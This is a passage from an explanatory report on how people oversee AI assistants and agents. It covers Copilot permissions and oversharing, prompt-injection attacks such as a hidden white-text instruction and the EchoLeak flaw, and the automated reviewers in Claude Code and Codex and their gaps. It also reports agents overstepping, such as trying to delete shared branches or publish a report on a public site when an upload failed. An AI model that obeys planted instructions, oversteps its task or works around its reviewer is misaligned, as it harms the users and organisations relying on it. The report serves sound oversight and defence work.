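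People report clicking through more often than this. Press Gazette cites a survey in which 42% of those who use chatbots for news say they click through always or often. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) puts the figure at 4%, but as a share of all respondents, most of whom don't use chatbots for news. It also warns that people may misremember or give the answer that sounds better. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. None of these studies observed people at work.

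Links affect readers who never open them. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people trusted answers with citations more than answers without, even when the researchers had taken the links at random from other people's questions. People trusted answers with random links less than answers with relevant ones, and five links raised trust no more than one did. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which 4,927 American adults saw AI-generated search results on nine public issues. Adding links raised trust on average, and it made no difference whether the links were valid or invented. The effect was clear on only three of the nine issues, and the researchers measured trust by how people rated the answers, not by what they did with them. But if readers trust answers with bad links as much as answers with good ones, builders have less reason to improve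 the links.

Although links can make people careless, Li and Aral's participants clicked more and spent longer on results with links than on AI results without them. The same experiment also tested colouring the text according to the model's confidence. This lowered trust even when the colours also marked passages where the model was confident, so it made people warier in general, but not necessarily better at finding errors.

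### Cheaper checks, but more of them

Citations made each claim faster to check, but the number of claims grew. Suppose, for illustration, that finding evidence for a claim from scratch takes eight minutes, while opening a link and reading the passage takes two. Checking a chat answer with five uncited claims would take 40 minutes, and checking a research report with sixty cited claims would take two hours. That may still be much less time than writing the report would take, but people use these tools to save time, and many will check a few links or none.

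Checking a few claims is more useful for judging a report than for correcting it. If six of the sixty claims are wrong and the reader checks ten at random, she has about a two in three chance of finding at least one error, which would be good reason to distrust the rest. But on average she will miss five of the six errors. She can do better by starting with the claims her decision depends on.

Anyone can open a link and see whether the page is on the right topic, but it takes someone who knows the subject to notice that a court has overruled a case or that a rule applies only in another country. That person may also need to search separately for evidence against the report's conclusion. An employer who assigns link-checking to the most junior person in the office will mainly catch the errors that are easiest to see.

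## What changed when assistants could read mail and files?

A user who doubts an answer drawn from the web can open the pages it cites. When an assistant draws on company mail, documents and calendars, she can still open the files it cites, but she doesn't see everything it read and she didn't choose what it could read. An IT administrator made that choice, perhaps months earlier and without knowing what she would ask, so part of the oversight has moved to people who never see the answer.

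Suppose an account manager asks Microsoft 365 Copilot to prepare her for a client meeting. Like the search assistants, Copilot uses retrieval, but Microsoft explains that it searches the mail, chats and documents she has permission to open. TechTarget's *Understand Microsoft Copilot security concerns* notes that the user can't see what Copilot adds to her question. If the briefing leaves out a complaint the client sent to a colleague, she can't tell whether Copilot missed it, found it and left it out, or had no access to it.

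Administrators control this process mainly through file permissions, sensitivity labels, data-loss rules and consent to outside connections, which they set in advance. They can also read audit logs afterwards.

### Inherited permissions and the salary file

Copilot has the same permissions as the person using it. If she can't open the board's minutes, Copilot can't use them to answer her, however she words the question. This is a strong protection because it doesn't rely on the model's judgement. The model never receives the minutes, so it can't reveal them. ChatGPT's connections to services such as Google Drive work in much the same way. The user signs in to the service, and ChatGPT can then search what her account can open.

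Permissions are a weak safeguard at many companies because they are too broad. Suppose an HR officer saved a salary spreadsheet in 2019 in a folder open to all staff, because that was the easiest way to share it with two colleagues. Nobody else found it for years because they would have had to know which of several hundred folders to look in. Then the company buys Copilot. A salesman asks it what the people on his team earn, and it finds the spreadsheet and tells him.

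This problem is known as oversharing. The user's review doesn't prevent it, because the answer is correct, the link works, and the salesman has permission to open the file. The colleagues whose pay he has just read would object, but they don't know he has seen it.

Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* argues that Copilot is working as designed here, and that companies should treat oversharing as a problem of permissions and file ownership rather than of AI governance. It is right about the cause, but the salary file was fairly safe while nobody could find it, and Copilot removed that protection. Microsoft itself says that generative AI "amplifies the problem and risk of oversharing". Petri's first recommendation is also to keep Copilot out of the obviously risky areas, which seems to be a form of AI governance.

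Administrators can hide chosen sites from Copilot with a setting called Restricted Content Discovery, as Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) explains. Microsoft also offers assessments that look for overshared and unlabelled files. A scan can show that all staff can open a file, but not whether they should be able to. The staff handbook and the salary list may have the same settings, so somebody who knows what each file is for has to decide who should have access, and that person may have left the company.

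Assistants also check the permissions of the person asking, but other people may read the answer. Microsoft's Channel Agent answers questions in a Teams channel, where the whole group can see the response. According to Microsoft, it checks the asker's permissions but not the other members', so it could summarise a document that some of them aren't allowed to open. It warns the asker about this, and administrators can turn it off. A manager who pastes a Copilot summary into an email to her team gets no such warning.

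### Sensitivity labels

A sensitivity label marks a document or email as, for example, "Confidential". It can also encrypt the document and limit what each reader may do with it. If a reader has the right to view a document but not to copy text from it, Microsoft's Copilot will give her a link but no summary. When Copilot writes a new document from labelled ones, the new document normally inherits a label, which makes it harder for a summary of a confidential memo to circulate without a label.

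If a document's label doesn't encrypt it, Copilot can still read the document unless a separate rule excludes it. Labelling a shared workspace doesn't label the files and messages inside it, so marking the HR team's site "Confidential" doesn't protect a salary spreadsheet stored there. According to Microsoft's documentation from spring 2026, Copilot also doesn't recognise the labels that protect Teams chats and meetings, or those on data from outside sources.

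Somebody also has to apply the labels. Britain's National Health Service enrols organisations in a central label policy before they receive Copilot licences, according to its guide *Onboarding to M365 Copilot*. But an NHS policy for Copilot users states that Copilot can access everything staff have permission to view, except items labelled "Official Sensitive", and that staff must always label sensitive information. The administrators' control therefore depends on many small decisions by busy staff. Patient Safety Learning, a British charity, published an account by an NHS patient safety manager who panicked when they discovered that Copilot could see confidential files. The manager found the NHS advice vague and felt that it shifted the risk onto staff.

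### Data-loss rules and the confidential emails

Data-loss rules tell Copilot what to do with sensitive material. Microsoft lets administrators stop Copilot from using any file or email that has a certain label. They can also make it refuse questions that contain, for example, a credit card number, or answer such questions without searching the web. In spring 2026 these rules had some sizeable gaps:

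- The label rules did not cover calendar invitations or emails sent before 2025.
- For stored files, they covered only Microsoft's online services SharePoint and OneDrive.
- Copilot checked the text that a user typed but not the files she uploaded, so it could refuse a single card number and accept a spreadsheet of thousands.
- A blocked document could still appear among the citations, and a title like "Leeds office closure plan" gives away the secret by itself.

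In early 2026 one of the label rules also stopped working properly, and Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled confidential that the rule should have excluded. In a service notice of 3 February, quoted by Office365ITPros, Microsoft attributed the problem to a code error that affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders. The problem dated back to at least 21 January. The Stack, a technology news site that saw Microsoft's alerts, reports that the company began to deploy a fix within three hours of logging the fault but was still monitoring it on 19 February.

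Microsoft told ITPro that users had written the affected emails themselves, and that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). That is plausible given the two folders, although TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026) presumes that Copilot could also read incoming messages in the same threads. Microsoft's claim that its data protection policies "remained intact" is harder to accept, because Copilot wasn't following the rule even though it was still in the settings. The case is good evidence that a control failed but weak evidence of any harm, because Microsoft did not answer The Stack's question about whether sensitive information had leaked within organisations.

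The failure was also easy for administrators to miss. Tony Redmond, who runs Office365ITPros, learned of it from a reader's comment, though his own Microsoft 365 system was affected. By then Microsoft had fixed it. He tested the rule by sending a confidential email about a fictitious "Project Bunny" and asking Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but couldn't disclose the contents. This test takes a few minutes, and an administrator who ran it weekly would probably have noticed the fault in January.

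### Consent to connectors

A connector links an assistant to another service, such as a customer database. According to Microsoft's 2024 guidance, administrators can see what data each connector needs before choosing which ones their staff may use. Collab365 Spaces' *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain* reports that the August 2026 version keeps this arrangement for agents. An employee can sign in and approve the permissions herself for an agent that works on her behalf. Microsoft requires an administrator's approval for an agent that runs under its own identity, because it might reach several people's data.

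Administrator consent keeps out unvetted services, but the administrator approves a kind of access, such as reading customer records, and can't foresee each question that will use it. Company data may also leave Microsoft's systems. According to the 2024 guidance, when Copilot uses an outside plugin, it writes a query based on the user's question, her earlier conversations and the data she can access. The service that receives the query handles it under its own terms.

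Web search works similarly. In the guidance's example, a user tells Copilot that her company may acquire a firm called Fabrikam and asks for a summary of its finances. Copilot searches Bing for "Fabrikam strategy" and "Fabrikam financials". It leaves out the possible acquisition, and Microsoft says Copilot also removes the identities of the user and her company. The chat window displays the searches, so here the user can see some of what Copilot is doing, though probably too late to stop it.

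All these controls apply only to tools that the company has connected. Purview, Microsoft's data protection software, can cover the enterprise versions of ChatGPT and Claude if an administrator links them to it. It detects the ordinary version of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini through browser activity. On company computers running Windows, it can warn or block staff who paste card numbers into such sites. None of these measures covers an employee who photographs the salary file with her own phone and uploads the picture to a personal chatbot.

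### Audit logs

The audit log gives administrators their closest view of what Copilot read. According to Microsoft, it records who used Copilot, when and in which application, which files and emails Copilot opened, and any labels on them. It also records when a rule blocked access. In the salary example, the log would show that the salesman's question led Copilot to open the spreadsheet.

Microsoft's overview of Purview says the log also captures the text of the question and answer, but its page on Copilot's limitations says it doesn't, and the list of log fields includes only an identification number for each message. The text is in the user's mailbox, where administrators can find it with a search tool meant for legal evidence. Someone investigating a complaint may therefore need to combine the two records. Even together they may be incomplete, because the log doesn't show when Copilot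 in Teams has used a meeting transcript.

Reading the log routinely is also impractical. If 2,000 employees each ask ten questions a day, it gains 20,000 entries daily, many of which list several files. Administrators can search for labelled files, but that search will miss the salary spreadsheet if nobody labelled it. An administrator who finds the entry a week later can restrict access to the folder, but the salesman has already seen what his colleagues earn.

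### Prompt injection

Permissions, labels and data-loss rules mostly control what an assistant may read, and don't protect well against harmful text in something it is allowed to read. Prompt injection is text placed in a document, message or web page that an AI system wrongly treats as an instruction. It works because a language model receives the user's request and the retrieved documents together and can't reliably tell which parts are instructions. In *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Adir Gruss of the security company Aim Security compares this to a person doing everything he reads.

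Suppose a supplier sends a purchasing manager an email that tells AI assistants, in white text on a white background, to describe the supplier as already approved. The manager asks her assistant to summarize the week's offers and reads that the supplier is already approved. She sees nothing odd in the summary. She asked for it to avoid reading the emails, and even if she opened this one, she wouldn't see the instruction.

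The harm may also occur outside the answer the user reads. In June 2025 Aim disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider extract internal data by sending an email, without the user clicking on anything or being able to trace what had happened. Microsoft said it had fixed the flaw before it affected any customers, and GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a public vulnerability record, includes a US government assessment from that month that lists no exploitation. Telling users to check Copilot's answers more carefully would not have stopped such an attack.

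Permissions don't prevent these attacks either, because the assistant reads with the victim's access and anyone can send her an email. Builders can try to detect planted instructions, and Copilot's audit log records when Microsoft's detector has found one in a file. If there is no such entry, there may have been no attack, or the detector may have missed it. Gruss thinks a lasting solution requires a clearer separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data, in the models or in the software around them. Aim sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits if the problem sounds serious. Microsoft took five months to fix EchoLeak, and the OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) describes a later Copilot flaw that also involved prompt injection.

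### What access rules can't judge

The administrator's best argument for access rules is that they work even when the model makes a mistake and the user isn't paying attention. An attacker who takes over an assistant through a planted instruction should still get only what the victim could open, so narrower permissions limit the loss. The case of the confidential emails partly supports this argument, because the data-loss rule failed but, by Microsoft's account, the underlying permissions still worked. That is a good reason to have both.

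But an access rule determines only whether a person may read a file, and the same file can have proper and improper uses. An HR manager needs to see sickness records to arrange sick pay. Suppose she asks Copilot to use them to rank her staff for redundancy. She has permission to open every file involved, labels and data-loss rules might not block the request, and the log would show an HR manager reading HR files. The ranking might also summarise the records accurately. The problem is her purpose, which the administrator who set the permissions had no way to know.

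Organisations can set rules about what an assistant may be used for, but people have to apply them. NHS England's *Microsoft 365 Copilot template DPIA*, a form for assessing risks to personal data, advises health organisations to review different uses of Copilot separately, because the risk varies with the use. The NHS policy for Copilot users forbids using it for direct patient care or anything that requires clinical judgement. File permissions can't enforce that ban, because a doctor may need the same letter to plan a clinic's appointments and to treat the patient. The ban therefore depends on the doctor knowing and following the policy.

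## How can a person supervise an agent that acts?

Unlike an assistant that only reads files, an agent can cancel a meeting or email a customer, so the person supervising it has to prevent, check or repair actions as well as judge text. The supervisor also has more chances to step in than someone reading chat answers, because an agent's task has many steps.

Suppose a training coordinator tells an agent to move next month's first-aid course from the 12th to the 19th, update the bookings spreadsheet and email everyone who has booked. Her company runs the course in both Leeds and York, with a spreadsheet for each, and she means Leeds. The agent changes the date in the Leeds spreadsheet but takes the email addresses from the York one. Forty people in York are about to read that their course has moved, and the people in Leeds will turn up on the wrong day. (The example and its timings are invented.)

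### Before the agent starts

The easiest way to control an agent is through the instruction it is given. The coordinator could have added "in Leeds" in two seconds, but she can't see how the agent will interpret her words, and people tend to leave out whatever seems obvious. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's log of incidents with its agents. One user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a software project), and it tried to delete branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only those on their own computer. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else.

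She can also write a limit into the instruction, such as "don't send anything until I've read it". According to Anthropic, an automated reviewer in Claude Code blocks actions that would break such a limit, and the agent can't lift the limit by deciding that the condition has been met. But the limit can be lost if Claude Code condenses a long conversation and removes the message that stated it. For a guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, a setting that blocks a type of action whatever else the user has allowed.

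A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files, networks and systems an agent can reach. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* explains that Cowork works in a temporary environment on Anthropic's servers and can normally reach only the folders the user has connected from her computer. If the coordinator had connected only the Leeds folder, the agent couldn't have taken addresses from a York spreadsheet stored elsewhere on her computer. A sandbox takes a few minutes to set up, and more time whenever a task needs something new. It doesn't show her what the agent does with what it can reach, and an agent with access to her mail can still send a bad email. It also doesn't cover "computer use", in which the agent clicks and types on her screen and can open files outside the connected folders.

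Some agents offer a plan for approval. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the files and writes a plan, and normally can't edit anything until the user accepts it. The user can rewrite the plan first. Reading it takes a minute or two and is a good way to catch a wrong approach, such as a plan to cancel every booking and ask people to book again.

The coordinator's plan is to "email everyone on the bookings list", which is what she wants. She can't catch the mistake when she approves it, because the agent doesn't choose the York list until later. A plan that named the file would have helped, but one that settled every detail in advance would take nearly as long to read as the work would take to check.

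Accepting a plan can also reduce the supervision that follows. In Claude Code, a user can accept the plan and let the agent continue in auto mode, where the automated reviewer replaces most approval prompts, or accept it and keep a prompt for each edit. Some products have dropped the plan. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes an older side panel in which users who chose manual approval saw a plan listing the websites Claude would visit before it started. In the newer panel, Claude may ask a question or two and then starts work.

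### While the agent works

An approval prompt shows the coordinator one action before it happens. If the prompt lists the forty addresses and she recognises the names, she can stop the email. If it shows only "Send message to 40 recipients", she probably can't, because she expected about forty. The prompt also doesn't necessarily show which earlier step led to the action. Each prompt may take only ten seconds to answer, but the agent waits until she does, so she can't leave it running during a meeting. The newer Chrome panel's prompts include an option to allow everything on a website, which saves time on a booking site but would be risky on a webmail page.

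She can also watch the agent work and interrupt it, but this takes as long as the task does. Anthropic tells Cowork users not to expect to check every command, and to look instead for unexpected patterns, such as files or websites they didn't mention. The York spreadsheet is such a file, but she would have to notice its name among dozens of steps and react before the email went out. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review by Zhu and Cai (2026), warns against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. When an agent runs on a schedule, there may be nobody to press the button. Anthropic advises against scheduling tasks that send messages, make purchases or take other actions that are hard to undo.

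The agent's own questions can be the most efficient control. "Do you mean Leeds or York?" takes a few seconds to answer and would have prevented the problem. But the agent has to recognise that the instruction is ambiguous, and the coordinator can't see the questions it didn't ask. Auto mode makes this slightly worse because it encourages Claude to keep working instead of asking. Claude still asks when explicitly instructed to, so the coordinator could write "ask me if more than one file matches".

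### After the agent finishes

Afterwards she can review the result. The agent's closing message ("I emailed the 40 people who had booked") won't reveal the mistake, so she has to open her sent mail and check the names against the Leeds spreadsheet, which takes perhaps five minutes.

Programmers have better tools for supervising agents because their software shows every changed line. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes teams at Adobe and Nuro whose agents work without prompts and hand engineers finished pull requests, proposed changes that somebody reviews before they become part of the main project. Email has no such review step unless somebody adds one, for instance by letting the agent write drafts but not send them.

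The last control is undoing what the agent did. If the agent had changed the wrong spreadsheet, she could have restored yesterday's copy, if there was one, but she can't unsend forty emails. Builders take this difference into account. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without review, partly because developers can inspect those edits in their version history. Cowork asks before permanently deleting files, except when it deletes them through computer use.

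### From asking first to automated review

The first widely known agents asked for permission before important actions. Axios' *OpenAI's new Operator will do web tasks for you* (2025) describes a task from OpenAI's demonstration of Operator at its launch in January 2025, in which a user uploaded a photo of a handwritten grocery list and asked the agent to buy everything on it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*, the agent should ask for approval before it finalises a significant action, such as submitting an order or sending an email. It handed control to the user to enter passwords and payment details, and OpenAI had trained it to decline some tasks, including banking transactions.

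A shopper therefore didn't have to approve every click, but this depended on the model recognising which actions were significant. Operator could also stop because of text on the screen. Willison (2025) describes a screenshot in which it paused at the words "I can assist with any user request" and asked the user to mark them as safe.

ChatGPT agent, which absorbed Operator's functions in July 2025, kept this approach. Enterprise AI World's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT agent Bringing Agentic Capabilities to the Masses* reports that it asked permission before actions with "real-world consequences", such as purchases. For sensitive tasks, it also had a Watch Mode that paused the work when the user became inactive, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer*. Watch Mode is unusual because it lets the agent continue only while the user is active, though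 an active user may not be following what the agent does. OpenAI has since marked its launch page, *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), as outdated.

Google and Microsoft introduced agents with similar controls. Google's Gemini Agent, released in November 2025, asked for confirmation before making purchases or sending messages. Microsoft announced Copilot Cowork in March 2026 and described it as an agent that turns a request into a plan, with checkpoints where the user can confirm progress, make changes or pause.

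Claude Code was stricter at first. By default it asked for approval before every file change and command, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) explains. Developers could not start a large task and walk away, and some turned the checks off entirely with a setting named "dangerously-skip-permissions". Anthropic introduced auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a middle way. It began as a preview for Team plans, where an administrator had to approve it first, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*.

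Auto mode went from option to default in less than five months. Anthropic made it generally available on 10 July. From 14 August it was the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, while large companies on Enterprise plans still had to choose it. Recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan in interactive use, except for organisations with Anthropic's configuration for American health-privacy law, which start in manual mode. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans the following week, which extended it from programmers to office workers. Users who had already chosen another default in Claude Code kept it, though some received a one-time invitation to switch.

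### How auto mode decides

Anthropic has published a fairly detailed description of how auto mode works in Claude Code. Each action goes through these steps until one of them settles the matter:

1. The software applies any rules that the user or her employer has written. These can allow an action, block it or require a prompt. Auto mode ignores "allow" rules that are so broad that they would let the agent run almost any program.
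2. It lets the agent read files and edit those in the working folder, with a few exceptions. The first time the agent tries to read something outside that folder, for example, the user gets a prompt.
3. It sends nearly everything else to a classifier, a separate AI model that allows or blocks the action.

As Anthropic originally described it, the classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and errs towards blocking. The second reasons more carefully about any action the first one flags. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second reduced this to 0.4%. Adding the second stage means fewer interruptions for users, but it also lets a few more dangerous actions through.

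The classifier normally allows the agent to install software that the project already lists, read web pages, and upload its work to the project's own repository (the shared store of its code). It blocks many other actions, including sending sensitive data outside, mass deletion of cloud storage, releasing new software to customers, and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session.

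A user can clear many of these blocks by giving specific permission. Telling Claude that it can force-push (overwrite a project's shared history) isn't enough. The user must also name the branch, and her permission normally covers only one action. The classifier also treats "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an order. Anthropic found that in most cases where the classifier missed a dangerous action, it had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

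The classifier receives the user's messages and most of the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages it has read. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't use them to get an action approved. It removes the files and web pages because they may contain planted instructions, which a separate check scans for before the agent reads them. Without this material, however, the classifier can't tell whether an agent acting on "job abc123" looked up that ID or made it up.

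When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and has to find a safer route rather than a way around the block. In one case inside Anthropic, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, so Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once she approves the action. If the classifier fails to give a usable verdict, the software blocks the action. In an automated run with nobody to ask, the agent skips the action and continues with the rest of its task.

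Auto mode probably wouldn't stop the training coordinator's email from going to the wrong list. It checks for actions that are dangerous or go beyond the request. She asked for an email to the people who had booked, so an email about a booking would look ordinary. If the version in office apps has access to the same information as the one in Claude Code, it can't check which spreadsheet the addresses came from.

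### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a comparable system for its programming agent, Codex, in late April 2026. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. Codex works inside a sandbox, where by default it can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run commands, but can't use the network. When it needs to go beyond these limits, a second agent decides whether to allow it. OpenAI emphasises that this changes who reviews these requests and doesn't give Codex wider access.

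| | Auto mode (Claude Code) | Auto-review (Codex) |
|---|---|---|
| Actions it reviews | Most actions other than reading files and editing the working folder | Requests to go beyond the sandbox or other set limits |
| What the reviewer sees | The user's messages and most of the agent's actions | Also the agent's visible messages and relevant results, but not its hidden reasoning |
| Reviewing model | Claude Sonnet 5 by default | GPT-5.4 Thinking at launch |
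| After repeated blocks | Asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Stops the current turn after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of these and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of the seven cases, and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Interruptions therefore fell from 720 to three, but the proportions depend heavily on how a company sets up its sandbox. Auto-review also doesn't check the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox, so any valuable files there are exposed to the agent's mistakes.

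### What the person still decides

Under either system, the user sets the goal, chooses what the agent can reach, and handles whatever the reviewer leaves unresolved. Some actions require the user's permission in every mode. Claude in Chrome must ask before it enters potentially sensitive information into a website, and Anthropic prohibits it from making purchases or creating accounts at all.

Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business and its customers depend on. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends manual mode for sensitive work. Anthropic's advice for Cowork is broader. It advises users to switch to manual approval when a task touches sensitive files or accounts, when they use a tool for the first time, and when mistakes would be hard to undo, as with sending messages. Many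 office tasks, including the training coordinator's, end with sending a message. If auto mode is the default, she has to remember to turn it off for these tasks. Anthropic also tells users that they remain responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf, including in scheduled tasks.

The automated reviewer can also overrule the user, at least for a while. If Codex's Auto-review refuses an action, the user can approve one retry, but the reviewer examines the retry and may refuse again. Claude Code's auto mode is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

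### Prompts or an automated reviewer?

In Baum and Laux's terms, an approval prompt makes the person a gate, while auto mode makes her a switch for most actions, provided she is watching. The case for prompts is that somebody with authority agrees to each action before it happens, and she may know things the software doesn't, such as that the York course hasn't moved. She is also formally in charge, which matters to an employer who wants to know who allowed an action.

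Both builders reply that asking users for approval often gives them little real control. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and that in its experiment auto mode stopped many more of the dangerous commands than paid testers did. Trębacz and colleagues add that people who are tired of prompts switch to full access or write sweeping exceptions, which leaves them with less protection than before. They also argue that the agent doing the task should not handle approvals, since an agent built to complete tasks may treat an approval as another obstacle.

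This is a good argument against prompts that nobody reads, but a weaker one against careful review. Anthropic said the first version of auto mode was "arguably a regression" for somebody who carefully approves every action. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) quotes an Anthropic employee as saying that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack", but the company's documentation states that auto mode does not guarantee safety.

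A more serious worry is that the reviewer isn't independent. The company that sells the agent also supplies the reviewer, writes its default rules and publishes most of the evidence that it works. The company benefits when agents run for longer, and Anthropic promotes auto mode partly by reporting that teams who adopt it produce about 25% more pull requests. Two models from the same company may also share blind spots. Hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier stops the agent from persuading it, but doesn't correct a misunderstanding that both models share. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers misled Auto-review, and that it isn't a defence against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

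The builder can also change the rules after a user has decided to trust them. When Anthropic first described auto mode, it said that the mode blocked uploading changes directly to a project's main branch. According to the current documentation, the agent can upload to any branch of the repository it is working in, including the main one, although the classifier still checks the content. Anthropic has also added many new blocks. Users and employers can add their own rules, and anyone can read OpenAI's default policy, but few office workers will do either.

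Prompts were never fully independent of the builder, though. Operator showed one only when its model classified an action as significant, and the builder's software determines how much information a prompt contains. Going back to prompts would let the user decide again, but only about the actions the software selected.

Employers can reduce this dependence with controls outside the agent. A code repository can block changes to its main branch until a second person approves them, regardless of what the agent or its reviewer decides. The training company could set its mail system to hold any message with more than twenty recipients until the sender releases it from a screen that shows their names. The coordinator would then have a fair chance of spotting the York addresses, and she would need to check only the few emails that go to many people.

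## What do people who use agents do to oversee them?

Users can accept an agent's plans, answer its prompts and press a button to stop it, but they don't necessarily use these controls as the builders intended. Builders can count clicks in their own records, which cover a huge number of users but can't show whether anyone was paying attention. Other researchers have asked programmers what they do, but the answers are accurate only if programmers know their own habits and admit to them.

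### What the usage records show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from Claude Code and from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, but in the API data it sees only single actions and can't link them into sessions.

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops). Anthropic concludes that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. They start by approving each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, and later let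 the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

This is plausible, but people who reach 750 sessions are unusual. The approval figures cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 by February had averaged about five sessions a day. These users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start. Some of the increase may also come from people who never liked the default of approving every action.

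The rise in interruptions could also have happened without people paying more attention than before. Users who have switched off approval prompts can't steer the agent by refusing one, so they have to interrupt it instead.

Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some had received enough help to carry on alone (7%). The five published reasons don't include stopping the agent from doing something dangerous, but the list isn't exhaustive and some of the corrections may have been made for that reason. Claude also stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

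For the API, Claude judged from each action's context whether a person was involved. It found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. In a sample of nearly a million actions, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer.

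These figures are rough estimates. When Anthropic's researchers checked Claude's classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it said no human was involved, but it sometimes identified a human who wasn't there. For example, it could mistake a message that an agent was moderating for one from the agent's supervisor. Anthropic therefore treats the involvement figures as upper bounds. But it can't see whether a customer's staff reviewed the work later. Some of the actions were also probably tests with no real consequences.

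A task can involve many actions, so the share of tasks that include an irreversible action can be higher than 0.8%. If every action had the same 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task with 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one. In reality, some tasks include none and others end with one, as the training coordinator's did.

### Approvals, plans and settings

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, slightly below the 97% it reported in August. By contrast, Anthropic said users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented to them.

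Approval rates are weak evidence that people read plans but approve prompts without checking them. Anthropic more or less draws that conclusion, and it may be right, but most prompts probably concern routine commands, so even a perfectly careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. In OpenAI's own example, an automated reviewer approved 99% of requests, and boredom can't explain that rate. If one prompt in a hundred should be refused, users who refuse three in a hundred could be catching every bad one or none of them.

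Plans are different because there are often several reasonable ways to do a job. A user may reject a safe plan because she prefers another approach or wants to add a detail. Still, the 39% shows that many people read plans closely enough to object to something, which no one can infer from the prompts.

Refusals fell from 7% to 3% between the two reports. Growing fatigue could explain the drop, as could better models or a different mix of users.

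The settings data are better evidence that people want fewer prompts, because changing a setting takes a deliberate step. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version in June 2026 had written a rule that lets some shell commands (instructions to the computer's operating system) run without a prompt. By its count, 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which in practice is much the same, because a Python script can delete a folder or send its contents to a website. Some of them may not realise this, since allowing Python sounds like allowing one program.

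Sixty-two percent of users had at some point run Claude Code with its permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default, so it had a reason to choose ones that make manual approval look bad. The figures also don't show what other protections those users had. Turning off the prompts inside a sandbox is much less risky than doing so on a computer with access to live systems.

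Programmers describe similar habits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true share is probably higher, because people don't always notice this change. One interviewee felt that manual approval defeated the point of a faster tool if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

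### Four forms of oversight work

Answering prompts is only a small part of what developers do to supervise agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews from July and August 2025 with 17 developers who regularly used agents at work. All three researchers work at Microsoft, as did 12 of the developers. The researchers identified four forms of oversight work, though they arrived at this division partly because they asked what developers did before, during and after a task.

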